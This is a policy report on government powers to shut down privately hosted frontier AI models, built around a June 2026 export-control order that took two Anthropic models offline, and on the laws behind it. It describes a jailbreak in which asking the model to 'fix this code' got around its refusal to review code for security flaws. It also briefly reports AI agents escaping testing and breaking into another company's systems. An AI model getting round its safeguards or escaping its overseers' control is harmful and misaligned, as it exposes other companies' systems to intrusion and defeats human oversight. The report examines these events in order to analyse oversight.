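# Democratic accountability for government powers to shut down privately run frontier AI systems

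## What a shutdown power is and what makes it accountable

A shutdown power is a government's legal authority to make a private company limit, suspend, withdraw or disable an AI model. The dispute is about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, which a small number of companies build and sell. Until recently, those companies decided when to withdraw a model. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a study of how developers can respond when a released model turns out to be dangerous, describes two cases. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of its toxic output, and Meta withdrew its Galactica model after three days because it made things up. In June 2026 the decision came from the US government. The Commerce Department sent a letter to Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and the company took its two most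 advanced models offline worldwide for 18 days. In Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), a US official confirmed that the department had sent the letter.

### How a model reaches its users, and who can cut it off

Training an AI model produces its weights, a very large set of numbers. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model, but few people have that much. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, describe data centres with tens of thousands of specialised chips, which AI developers often rent from cloud companies because building them costs so much up front. The developer usually keeps the weights on those servers and sells hosted access. A customer's request travels over the internet to the data centre, the model computes an answer there (a step called inference), and only the answer travels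 back, so the customer never receives a copy of the model.

Some customers send requests to a model through the developer's own website or apps. Others go through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, whose cloud platforms resell access to businesses. Anthropic named both routes when it announced the return of one of the June models in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The businesses then build the model into their own products, so a person can depend on a frontier model without knowing which one. All these routes depend on one developer, even though they look like separate suppliers to the customer. When Anthropic withdrew Fable 5, Amazon's and Microsoft's platforms and the coding assistant GitHub Copilot lost it at the same moment, according to The State of AI's *The Amazon phone call that switched off Fable 5* (2026).

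The company, not the state, normally carries out a shutdown, because the company has the accounts, the passwords and the list of servers. Officials can threaten it with penalties. Even with a new statute, a government would rely on private firms' cooperation, as DW pointed out in *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026).

How hard it is to shut down an AI system depends on who does it. In Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?* (2026), Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, considers it technically trivial to cut the servers' power or network connection locally, but almost impossible to do so across the globe. The Indian Express' *What is a kill switch* (2026) gives part of the reason: the infrastructure behind a model sits in many data centres with backup systems for this kind of outage. A developer can reach all of its own servers through its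 own software, but an outsider disconnecting cables at each site cannot reach them all.

Another arrangement, proposed by Heim and colleagues, would have cloud companies enforce the rules by refusing computing power to developers that break them. Mark Nitzberg, who directs an AI research centre at Berkeley, suggested to Hall that every data-centre chip could need a message from the authorities each minute to keep working. That would give the state direct control of the switch, but existing hardware is far from supporting it. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) graded the readiness of such measures. They saw no technological hurdle to controls at the data-centre level, but controls inside the chips lacked even working prototypes.

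A shutdown power does little once a model's weights have been published or stolen, because other people can run the model on their own machines. Barnett and colleagues judge that preventing its use then becomes very hard, and O'Brien and colleagues leave openly released models out of their framework for the same reason. In practice, a shutdown power is a power over hosted models, so it most affects companies that have kept their weights private.

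### Ability, authority and decision

A shutdown power is usually called a "kill switch". In *The Law of Stop*, a study of how law has handled stopping machines from railways to AI, Perez (2026) objects that the phrase makes an institutional problem look like an engineering one. The phrase treats as one thing the technical ability to stop a model, the legal authority to order a stop, and the decision to use that authority.

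Perez's starting example, an escalator accident, shows that people can have both the ability and the authority to stop a machine without deciding to do so. In February 2026 a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston, and his clothing caught in the steps. There was a marked stop button that anyone present was free to press. Riders walked past for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped the escalator, and the man died ten days later.

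With AI, the legal authority to shut down a system and the practical ability to do so do not always go together. *AI kill switch* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark told the BBC that most laboratories already have ways to shut down their systems, but that lawmakers would have to make such safeguards mandatory. Those laboratories have the ability without a legal duty to maintain it. A government might also have the authority to order a model withdrawn but be unable to make the order effective because the weights are already public. And sometimes nobody knows whom to order. In July 2026, Perez recounts, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped onto the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days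 later. Until then, even an official with full legal power over developers would not have known which one to order to act.

Perez also tried to measure which element tends to be missing. Two language models from different laboratories classified some 1,400 incidents of AI harm, and in about 80 per cent of the 1,213 that Perez retained there was no stop. Where a stop had been possible, the missing element was mostly legal or institutional for informational, economic and societal harms, and mostly technical for physical harms and for agentic systems (those that carry out tasks on their own). Because language models did the classifying, the exact shares should be treated with some caution. The split still suggests that a statute would need both to grant authority to stop a system and to require a switch, since either one alone would do little about some of these harms.

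The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, puts the developer's duty to keep a shutdown capability and the government's authority to order its use in separate provisions. The decision to use it is harder to legislate for. As Nitzberg told Hall, people would have to make that decision, possibly before they have all the facts. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Klaassen and Frazier (2026) criticize the push for kill switches for leaving unclear who activates them, what they shut off and when that is justified.

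### What an order can require

Full withdrawal is only the bluntest option. O'Brien and colleagues sort the measures open to a developer into five groups, and a government could in principle order any of them:

- blocking particular users, or serving only those on an approved list;
- capping how often people can use the model;
- disabling or restricting an ability, for instance by filtering out code that looks like malware;
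- forbidding certain uses, such as high-stakes ones, or cutting the model off from outside tools;
- shutting the model down, which can mean taking it off the market, cutting the power or destroying it.

The Kill Switch Act has a similar scale of measures and usefully adds two more, reducing the computing power available to the model and moving the services that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version. The choice of measure greatly affects people who had no part in the dispute. O'Brien and colleagues warn that a full shutdown can break the applications customers have built, and that in some industries this could cause deaths or serious economic damage. An official who orders a full shutdown without first trying a milder measure therefore has more to explain than one who orders a filter.

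A government can also get a shutdown without ordering one. A licence requirement forbids a transaction until an official permits it, so a company without the licence has to stop. The June letter was an export control that barred foreign nationals from the two models. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everybody. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026), a paper on national AI capability, reports that legal commentators regarded this as the first use of export controls against access to a running model, as opposed to shipments of chips or transfers of weights. Unlike an order with an end date, which lapses if officials do nothing, a licence requirement with no end date stays in force until they lift it.

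### Five questions about accountability

People use "accountability" for almost anything good in government. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines it more narrowly, in a way that is easier to test, as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a parliament, a court or an audit office. The actor has to explain and justify what it did, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Publishing information is not enough on this view, because nobody in particular has to examine it. The forum does not have to punish anyone, but the possibility of consequences distinguishes being held to account from just putting out a statement.

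Bovens's definition concerns past conduct. A power to switch off a widely used service also needs rules set in advance, since a court or parliament can hardly judge an order against a standard that nobody wrote down. Together, these requirements amount to five questions to ask about any shutdown power.

1. Who authorised the power? A legislature may have written it for this purpose, or an agency may have found it in an older law about something else.
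2. What must the official show before using it? The threshold might be a harm that has already happened, one that is about to happen, or only a suspicion. Somebody also has to settle what counts as evidence.
3. Whom must the official tell? The company needs to know what to fix, customers need to know what they are losing, and the legislature needs enough to ask sensible questions. There can be good reasons to keep a security flaw out of the newspapers for a while, but they are weaker reasons for keeping it from a judge.
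4. Who can review the order or end it? Speed matters here, because a ruling that comes after the model is back online does nothing for the people who lost it. So does the route back. Perez examined forty legal instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam, of which seven contain binding duties to stop a system, and none fully settles when operation may resume.
5. What follows if the decision was wrong? A mistaken order may entitle the company to compensation, or cost an official a job, or have no consequences at all. The opposite mistake, leaving a dangerous model running, is harder to pursue, since there is no order for anyone to review.

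A power can do well on one of these and badly on another. For example, a clear statute may permit secret orders, or a government may widely publicise an order that has no clear basis in statute.

The executive has the intelligence reports and the technical staff, and it can act within hours. It is also the branch that needs watching, because the same officials may gather the evidence, interpret it and sign the order. Legislatures grant the authority and set its limits. They can question officials in public, withhold money, and rewrite or repeal the law, but all of this takes time and depends on finding out what happened. Courts can act only after somebody brings a case. They then decide whether the law allowed the order and whether the official followed the required procedure, and they can suspend or cancel the order. Bovens notes that a parliament typically judges a minister to whom it has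 delegated power, while a court has delegated nothing and applies the law. Voters have less direct control. In the United States, they elect the president and Congress, but not the cabinet secretary who signs a shutdown order.

### Who answers to the public

A private firm that runs a dangerous system answers to its owners and customers, and voters cannot remove its managers. Vermeer told Hall that incentives discourage firms from using a kill switch even where one is easy to build, because a shutdown hurts their competitive position and disrupts their operations. Anthropic accepted in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that government should be able to block unsafe deployments, provided that a statute sets out a fair and transparent process.

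But an official who can switch the system off may not answer to an electorate either. Voters have very little to judge if the order is secret, its legal basis is vague, and the model returns before any court hears a case. Adding an independent overseer does not obviously solve this. In September 2026 the governor of California asked a panel of experts to consider a mandatory emergency shutoff for frontier models, with independent verification that it works. *The FSF's Warning on AI Kill Switches* (FOSS Force, 2026) reports the response of Greg Farough of the Free Software Foundation, which campaigns for users' control over their own computing. He said that neither the companies nor even a well-meaning independent organisation deserved that trust. Whether or not he is right, every new overseer also needs to answer to somebody.

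There are four main positions on what to do. Defenders of executive discretion argue that only the executive has the speed and secret information to stop a dangerous model in time, and that it needs broad authority to do so. Advocates of a narrow statute want the legislature to define the power, with a stated threshold for using it, time limits and court review. Opponents of any government shutdown power expect officials to turn it against companies or speech they dislike, and prefer to rely on ordinary law and the developers' own controls. Supporters of public control think a shutdown power leaves too much in private hands, and want democratic institutions to own or govern the data centres, chips and cloud services that the models run on.

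## The eighteen-day shutdown of two Anthropic models in June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Anthropic later explained that the two share one underlying model but differ in their safeguards. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, a programme in which companies look for flaws in their own software before attackers find them. Fable 5 was for the general public and came with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check each exchange and block requests that look like hacking. Anthropic deliberately set these to block many harmless requests as well.

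Anthropic says the model underlying Fable finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Fable was fit for general sale only because of its safeguards, so a way around them was bound to worry officials in Washington.

### From the launch to the letter

That week researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, tested Fable and found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) gives the fullest reconstruction of what came next. Amazon told Anthropic about the jailbreak. On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on a call with White House officials about something else, and they encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy spoke to Bessent the same day and also said he was worried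 about the hacking abilities of all frontier models, including those of other companies.

The warning may not have been an accident, although this version makes it sound like one. A person familiar with Amazon's discussions said that Amazon was answering the administration's request for feedback (Cai and Haslett, 2026, *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours*). At least five other companies called senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

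On Friday, Bessent, White House cyber director Sean Cairncross, chief of staff Susie Wiles and others met to discuss a response. The two sides disagree about the next few hours. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. A person close to Anthropic told Cai and Haslett that officials first asked for its chief executive, Dario Amodei, at around noon, and that he was on the phone within 75 minutes. Amodei then joined three calls with about half a dozen officials, including Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Eastern time, and both models were offline by about 10 pm.

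Many accounts mention a 90-minute deadline. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 pm and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without further details. Duncan, De Vynck and colleagues report the same figure in the Washington Post article *White House orders Anthropic to take down AI model Fable*, citing two people familiar with the discussions. The deadline is well supported, though only by unnamed people, and Anthropic did not mention it in its public statement. Officials set it in the phone call, not the letter, and it would have expired at 2:30 pm, almost three hours before the letter arrived. If the timing is right, officials demanded a complete shutdown that afternoon before they had issued any formal order.

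### Why a bar on foreigners cut off everyone

In his letter, Lutnick required Anthropic, until further notice, to apply for a licence before any export, re-export or transfer of either model to any destination, or to any "foreign person" anywhere. *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story reprinted by News Times, quotes the main passage. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company did not comply, but he did not tell it to switch anything off.

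The phrase "foreign person" had the widest effect because of the deemed-export rule, which treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. A German engineer's use of Fable in California would count as an export to Germany. The rule does not cover permanent residents (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*), so Anthropic would have had to distinguish green-card holders from people on work visas. The restriction also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, some of whom it might have needed to fix the problem.

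The requirement took effect immediately. Anthropic could not make such checks in real time, so it cut off all its customers. The decision to cut off Americans was technically the company's, but officials had reportedly asked by phone that afternoon for a full withdrawal, so the result can hardly have surprised them.

### Two accounts of the jailbreak

David Sacks, the former White House AI czar and still co-chair of the president's council of science and technology advisers, gave the administration's account in a post on X on June 13. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) summarises it. He said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a way through the guardrails that separate the consumer product from the full hacking abilities of Mythos. The administration asked Amodei to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and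 he declined. It then imposed the export control "reluctantly" and wanted to lift it once Anthropic had patched the flaw. Sacks thought a bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon had to be serious. In his view, the company had put its consumer product ahead of safety, even though it had lobbied for Mythos to be regulated as a cyberweapon.

Sacks's account is second-hand, since he presented it as what he believed after talking to people inside and outside government. Anonymous officials said much the same in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). One complained that Anthropic knew a jailbreak could happen and released the model anyway. Officials also claimed that the company had failed to honour a June 2 executive order on AI and cybersecurity. That complaint is odd because, as Rasser (2026) points out in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, the order set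 up a voluntary framework for testing models and disclaimed any licensing requirement.

Anthropic published its account on the night of the shutdown. It said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. The jailbreak amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic said it had seen a demonstration that found a few minor vulnerabilities, all already known, which other public models could find without any bypass. Before the launch, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards, and according to Anthropic none had found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities. Anthropic thought that no developer could rule out narrow jailbreaks, and that recalling models because of them would stop new releases across the industry.

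It is unclear whether Anthropic refused to act. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that the company first said it would do nothing because the issue was not real. A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to resolve it. Both accounts could fit the calls that Cai and Haslett describe, in which Amodei argued that the bypass was specific and much less dangerous than a general one. Officials who wanted the model gone within 90 minutes could easily have heard that argument as a refusal.

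It is also unclear whether the government had approved the launch. Anthropic said it had explicit approval to release Fable. Two days earlier, a source close to the company had told Axios only that the company had notified the government several times and that the government had not objected. Whether the government approved the release or merely did not object affects how much responsibility it shares for it.

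### What has come out about the evidence

Much of the public detail about Amazon's report comes from Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security and has held government advisory roles on cybersecurity. Anthropic asked her to review the report, and her findings are in Kahn (2026), *‘Fix this code’*. The researchers gave Fable code with known vulnerabilities. It refused to review the code for security issues, but when they typed "fix this code" it produced patches, which they turned by hand into scripts for testing the repairs. An attacker could use the same trick, since a model has to locate a flaw before it can repair it. But Moussouris thought the ability to find and repair flaws was what defenders most need from such a model, and that trying to block it would only weaken the model for defence. About 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to rescind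 the controls, arguing that other models could do similar work.

Anthropic chose Moussouris, which is a reason for some caution, but she told The Atlantic that the company was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026).

On June 30, Anthropic published the results of its own tests, in which three less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities as Fable had. Anthropic also disclosed that in one case Fable had produced code showing how to exploit a flaw, which its June 12 statement had left out. Every model it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. If these results are correct, the jailbreak gave an attacker very little that was not already available elsewhere. The omission still matters because a working exploit sounds much worse than a list of minor bugs and may help explain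 the officials' alarm.

Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, but it also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding. The company could therefore do much of what Sacks said the government had asked for, but the work took part of about two weeks of talks, not 90 minutes, and it made the product somewhat worse for defenders, as Moussouris had predicted. Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing body, examined the old and new safeguards. According to Anthropic, they agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. That judgement of the old safeguards is hard to reconcile with an emergency order, but the public knows of it through Anthropic, which benefits from it.

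The government has offered much less detail. A White House official told Cai and Haslett that the administration had run Amazon's findings past the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, and that officials felt they had "proof". That could mean the NSA repeated the jailbreak and reached abilities unique to Mythos, or only that it confirmed the prompt worked. The dispute depends on which of these happened. More than three weeks after the order ended, Rasser still listed the technical details, and whether any third party had validated them, as unclear. The public evidence, most of which comes from Anthropic, favours the company's position on how serious the flaw was.

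### How the order ended

Anthropic announced the directive on June 12, but the public did not see Lutnick's wording until Bloomberg obtained a copy and reported it on June 16. The Commerce Department declined to comment. By then, senior technical staff from Anthropic had travelled to Washington and met department officials. Herrera and Nolan report that the talks ended without agreement.

The government first eased the shutdown two weeks after it began. In a June 26 letter quoted in Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026), Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards" now allowed certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5. An annex listed more than 100 US institutions, including companies and government agencies. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to serve them, their foreign employees or its own foreign staff. Lutnick did not mention Fable 5, which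 stayed offline even though it had more safeguards than Mythos 5. That makes sense if officials cared mainly about who the users were. Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, write that it was unclear what Anthropic had done to satisfy officials. They also report that Amodei had reduced friction by taking a hands-off role in the talks, while his co-founder Tom Brown met Lutnick.

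Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models in a third letter, on June 30, and Fable returned the next day. Baran (2026), in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, lists the commitments on which Lutnick based the decision. Anthropic agreed to:

- look for security risks and report them;
- work with the government on how it releases current and future models;
- disclose malicious activity involving Fable or Mythos.

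Lutnick also cited a new assessment of the risk that the models would end up in the wrong hands, and reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

In its own announcement, Anthropic went further and promised government testers earlier access to any model that significantly advances abilities relevant to national security, so that they could test it and its safeguards before a broad release. It also promised a "significant" allocation of computing power for government research and advance access to its reports on how people misuse its models. Anthropic presented some of this as a continuation of existing work, and it may have wanted to do much of it anyway. Still, a dispute over one jailbreak ended with commitments about models that did not exist yet. Ten days before the shutdown, the president had signed an order that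 kept such cooperation voluntary. But a company whose main product is offline is in a poor position to refuse, so it is hard to say how voluntary these promises were.

### China, the NSA and the claim of retaliation

The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the order. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites one unnamed person who said that officials acted partly because they suspected a China-linked group had used Mythos. Anthropic replied that the White House had not raised Chinese access in their conversations about the jailbreak. Officials had threatened export controls a couple of weeks earlier, after Anthropic gave Mythos to a foreign telecommunications company that they believed had ties to China, and Anthropic cut that company off. Herrera and Nolan also relay a Washington Post report that the NSA was pressing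 for emergency export controls before Fable was released. Amazon's finding may therefore have given officials a reason to do what some of them already wanted to do, although no official has said so on the record.

Others suspected that the shutdown was punishment. In March the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in a dispute over military use of its models, and officials had publicly insulted Amodei. Fortune (2026) reports that two days after the shutdown, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth posted that every passing day proved the Pentagon right to have thrown Anthropic out. An administration official told Axios "They screwed us", and a source complained to Axios that the company had consulted an expert, Moussouris, whom the administration saw as a "radical Democrat". The government also had no reported plans for similar controls on other models. An official said this was because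 none reached the level of Mythos.

All this documents hostility but does not show that it caused the order. Sacks denied that the order was connected to the earlier disputes, and a White House official called the Pentagon fight completely unrelated. Cai and Haslett do not name Hegseth among the officials who took part in the calls. OpenAI, which had no such feud, also limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model to government-approved partners in late June after a request from the administration, according to Wingrove and Metz. That suggests a wider worry about powerful models, though Anthropic received an order with criminal penalties rather than a request. Rasser thinks an objective observer could reasonably see personal animosity as a factor, and the evidence seems to support little more than that. A published finding about the jailbreak would have made the suspicion much easier to test.

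### The five questions applied

Congress had not written a power to withdraw AI models. The Commerce Department instead authorised the shutdown under older export-control law. Lutnick relied on the department's power to send one company an "is informed" letter, a private notice that it now needs a licence. Such a letter does not require the public consultation that a new rule normally would. Rozenshtein considered that legal basis plausible but doubted that it covers people using a model remotely.

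It is unclear what Lutnick had to show before using this power. He cited laws on technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence, but did not explain in his letter why these two models met that description. On June 18, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House of Representatives sent him twelve questions, which the Office of Rep. Liccardo published as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked for the factual basis and the technical evaluations, and whether the department had tested other models against the same standard. Anthropic conceded that the industry had no agreed way to grade a jailbreak, and that governments therefore had no agreed standard for when to act.

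Anthropic, its customers and Congress were all poorly informed. Anthropic heard about the concern by phone and only in outline, and its customers heard from Anthropic. When the four members of Congress wrote six days after the order, they were relying on public accounts and discussions with experts to learn what the department had done, and they had to ask whether it had given the company the facts and a chance to fix the problem. Keeping the prompt itself secret for a few days would have been defensible. It is harder to see why the standard and the legal basis also had to be secret, or why Congress could not have received the details in the classified briefing that the members offered to attend.

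The order had no end date. Lutnick explained how to apply for a licence but did not publish the criteria for granting one or for lifting the requirement. The House members also asked for those criteria and for the name of whoever would decide. The department that imposed the order also ended it, after private talks. A customer sued on June 23, but the controls were gone a week later.

The known consequences fell on the company and its users. Anthropic lost its two best models for more than two weeks while it was preparing to sell shares to the public, and it accepted continuing obligations to get them back. Rasser reports that the customer who sued, a legal technology firm, told the court that losing access was eroding its viability. The reported terms of the June 30 letter set out what happens if Anthropic breaks its promises, but they include no provision for a mistake by the department,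 such as compensation or an independent review of the evidence.

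## The legal powers the US government already holds

Lutnick acted under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department control "dual-use" items, meaning those with both civilian and military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies the act through the Export Administration Regulations, which cover software and technical information as well as physical goods. BIS normally controls an item by putting it on a public list, where exporters can look up which products need a licence for which countries. The list has more than 3,000 entries, according to LawAI's 2024 legal survey *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*. No entry covered the use of a model over the internet, so Lutnick sent an "is informed" letter instead.

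### The two provisions behind the June letter

BIS had regularly sent such letters before, mostly about chips. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), BIS usually tells an American company privately that it needs a licence to sell semiconductors or chip-making equipment to particular Chinese customers, and a broader public restriction often follows. The June letter instead covered every foreign person worldwide, a breadth that Just Security calls unprecedented.

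Lutnick cited two provisions, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the most detailed legal analysis of the letter. One was 15 C.F.R. 744.22, a regulation on exports that could help foreign military intelligence. It allows BIS to require a licence for "specific exports" that carry an "unacceptable risk" of being used in military-intelligence work. The work must involve one of a short list of countries, such as China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, or their military intelligence and reconnaissance units.

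This rule clearly covers a Chinese army intelligence unit, but it does not cover a German bank. The government's best answer is that the rule also covers diversion, since a user in Germany could be a front for somebody else and Anthropic could not check who its users were. But that reasoning would apply to almost anything sold online, and "specific exports" is an odd description of all use by all foreigners. BIS also reviews licence applications under this regulation with a presumption of denial, so it would normally refuse the licence that Lutnick told Anthropic to apply for.

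The other provision was 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), part of the 2018 act. It covers emerging technologies essential to national security and requires no link to military intelligence. The Commerce Secretary can impose "interim controls" on them, for example by informing a person that an export needs a licence. However, according to the text on FindLaw, these controls apply to technology that the government has already identified through an interagency process. In that process, the government must weigh how controls would affect the technology's development in the United States and whether they would slow its spread abroad, and it must allow a period for public comment.

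The four House members who wrote to Lutnick in June asked in their letter, published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo, whether he had followed that process. BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, gave a partial answer at a House hearing that S&P Global (2026) reported in July. He said that the "is informed" letter had not gone through interagency review and did not need to, because such letters do not require the sign-off that the State, Defense and Energy departments give on licence applications. That may be true of these letters in general, but it does not explain how Commerce could use section 4817, under which the interagency process comes before the control. The section allows interim controls only on technology "identified pursuant to" that process, so officials cannot impose them first and identify the technology later.

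Commerce would have to stretch the meaning of at least one of these provisions to defend a worldwide order issued in an afternoon. The regulation on military intelligence does not require public comment, but it does require a risk tied to particular countries. Section 4817 has no such country limit, but it requires public comment.

### Whether using a model counts as exporting it

Both provisions apply only when somebody exports, re-exports or transfers something. Whether hosted access counts depends on what reaches the foreign user.

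The weights are the easiest case. Rozenshtein calls them the actual technology, and sending them abroad or giving them to a foreign engineer in California would fit the ordinary meaning of an export or a deemed export. A January 2025 rule, summarised by JD Supra, already required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with 10<sup>26</sup> or more computing operations. Pillsbury points out that Commerce only announced a planned repeal in a May 2025 press release, though the Trump administration is often said to have repealed the rule then. The formal repeal came in November 2026, so the control was still legally in effect in June, although BIS had said it would not enforce it.

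A control on weights would have affected foreign employees who work directly with them, but not Anthropic's customers, who never receive the weights. It also would not have covered most openly released models because, according to LawAI, the regulations generally exclude software that anyone may freely copy and pass on.

It is harder to apply the regulations to a model's outputs. They define technology as information "necessary" to develop or use a controlled item, and Rozenshtein argues that some answers could meet that definition. If Fable wrote instructions for building a controlled hacking tool and a user in Berlin read them, a foreigner would have received technology in a fairly ordinary sense. But most answers contain nothing like that, so a ban on all use would need the further argument that Anthropic's filters could not stop the dangerous ones, a point the company and the government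 disputed. Harvard Law Review adds that Lutnick's letter named the two models, not any category of output, and did not identify the controlled items that the outputs might help someone build.

In the ordinary case, a foreigner sends a prompt and receives a harmless reply. Inside the United States, this is a deemed export only if it "releases" technology or source code. Harvard Law Review relies on a 2016 BIS rule under which a release has to reveal the technology itself. Briefly seeing an item is not necessarily enough, and neither is theoretical or potential access. A Fable customer sees an answer but not the weights, architecture or source code. BIS had also long treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations.

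The government's strongest reply is that access to a model gradually gives away the technology, through distillation. In distillation, someone sends a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. This can copy some of the first model's abilities without anyone stealing its weights. Anthropic has repeatedly warned that foreign laboratories, including DeepSeek in China, do this to its models, so it would find it hard to dismiss the risk.

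Harvard Law Review answers that the possibility of distillation should not make a chat with a model a release. It compares the chat to sharing object code, the form of ordinary software that computers run and people can barely read. Programmers produce object code from source code, which people can read. The regulations say that giving object code to a foreigner inside the United States is not a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

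The comparison is good but not decisive, because BIS chose to exclude object code and has not done the same for AI models. The exclusion also covers only deemed exports, so it helps a German in California more than a German in Berlin. For the user in Berlin, Anthropic's better argument is that the model stays on its servers and only the text of the answer crosses the border. Distillation takes a very large number of queries, so the risk of it would justify limits on bulk use or checks on suspicious accounts much more easily than a ban on ordinary requests, such as help with a spreadsheet.

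Commerce therefore had a solid claim to authority over the weights, an arguable one over some outputs, and a weak one over ordinary use, which was most of what the June order stopped.

### The bill that would settle the question

Congress has been considering a law on this point, the Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, five months before the shutdown. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) explains that BIS did not then regard providing cloud computing as an export. When two senators introduced their own version, the Office of Sen. Dave McCormick's *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025) said that the 2018 act "does not explicitly address remote access". The legislation weakens Commerce's case, since Congress would have little reason to add a power that the department already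 had, though legislators sometimes pass a law just to remove doubt.

The House text of the *Remote Access Security Act* would let the Commerce Department control a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network from somewhere other than the item's location. The Secretary would first have to determine that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The power would cover a foreign person using a server in Oregon, whether from California or Berlin. It would largely end the argument about "release" for hosted models.

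The bill would do much less for accountability. It would extend Commerce's power to send individual notices so that it also covers remote access, which means the department could keep using private letters. Commerce would have to keep two congressional committees informed of planned regulations, including the security risk and the economic effects, but this requirement would not cover a letter to one company, because such a letter is not a regulation. The bill also states that Commerce would not need the committees' approval.

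The Senate has not passed it. PolicySoup lists the House bill as referred to the Senate Banking Committee. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that congressional leaders agreed in early December to attach three other bills on chip exports to the annual defence bill, but not this one. If it does not pass before the new Congress takes over in January 2027, its supporters will have to start again.

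BIS has meanwhile begun regulating remote use of advanced chips without the Remote Access Security Act, through a rule that took effect on November 19. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that suppliers now need a licence to send such chips to a data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China or certain other countries. The rule includes another power to impose a licence requirement by private notice. BIS had earlier advised that selling computing capacity was not subject to its regulations, and it had supported the Act, apparently because it thought it needed new legislation. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) therefore reads the rule as an expansion of the bureau's claimed authority.

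The rule covers chips rather than models, and it still depends on a physical product that somebody ships or owns. It would not by itself justify another letter like Lutnick's, but it suggests that BIS no longer considers itself bound by its older, narrower view of remote access. Responsibility for the rule is also unclear. BIS's announcement (2026) described it as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, so a committee that asks BIS about the rule may be questioning the wrong officials.

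### Why ordinary review does not apply

The Administrative Procedure Act requires most federal agencies to publish a proposed rule, take comments and explain their final decision. A court can set the decision aside if it is arbitrary or lacks evidence. Section 4821 of the U.S. Code exempts officials acting under the 2018 export control act from the procedure act's sections on rule-making (553) and court review (701 to 706).

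The June order restricted Anthropic's models but not other companies' models, which Anthropic said could find the same flaws as Fable. Under ordinary review, a judge could have asked Commerce to explain the difference and cancelled the order if the answer was poor. Without that review, a challenger has to argue that Commerce went beyond the statute or violated the Constitution, which is harder to show than a badly reasoned decision. The customer who sued on June 23 argued that Commerce went beyond the statute because access is not a release. The exclusion has an exception for civil penalties, which Commerce can impose only after a formal hearing. To get that hearing, a company would have to break an order and risk the penalty.

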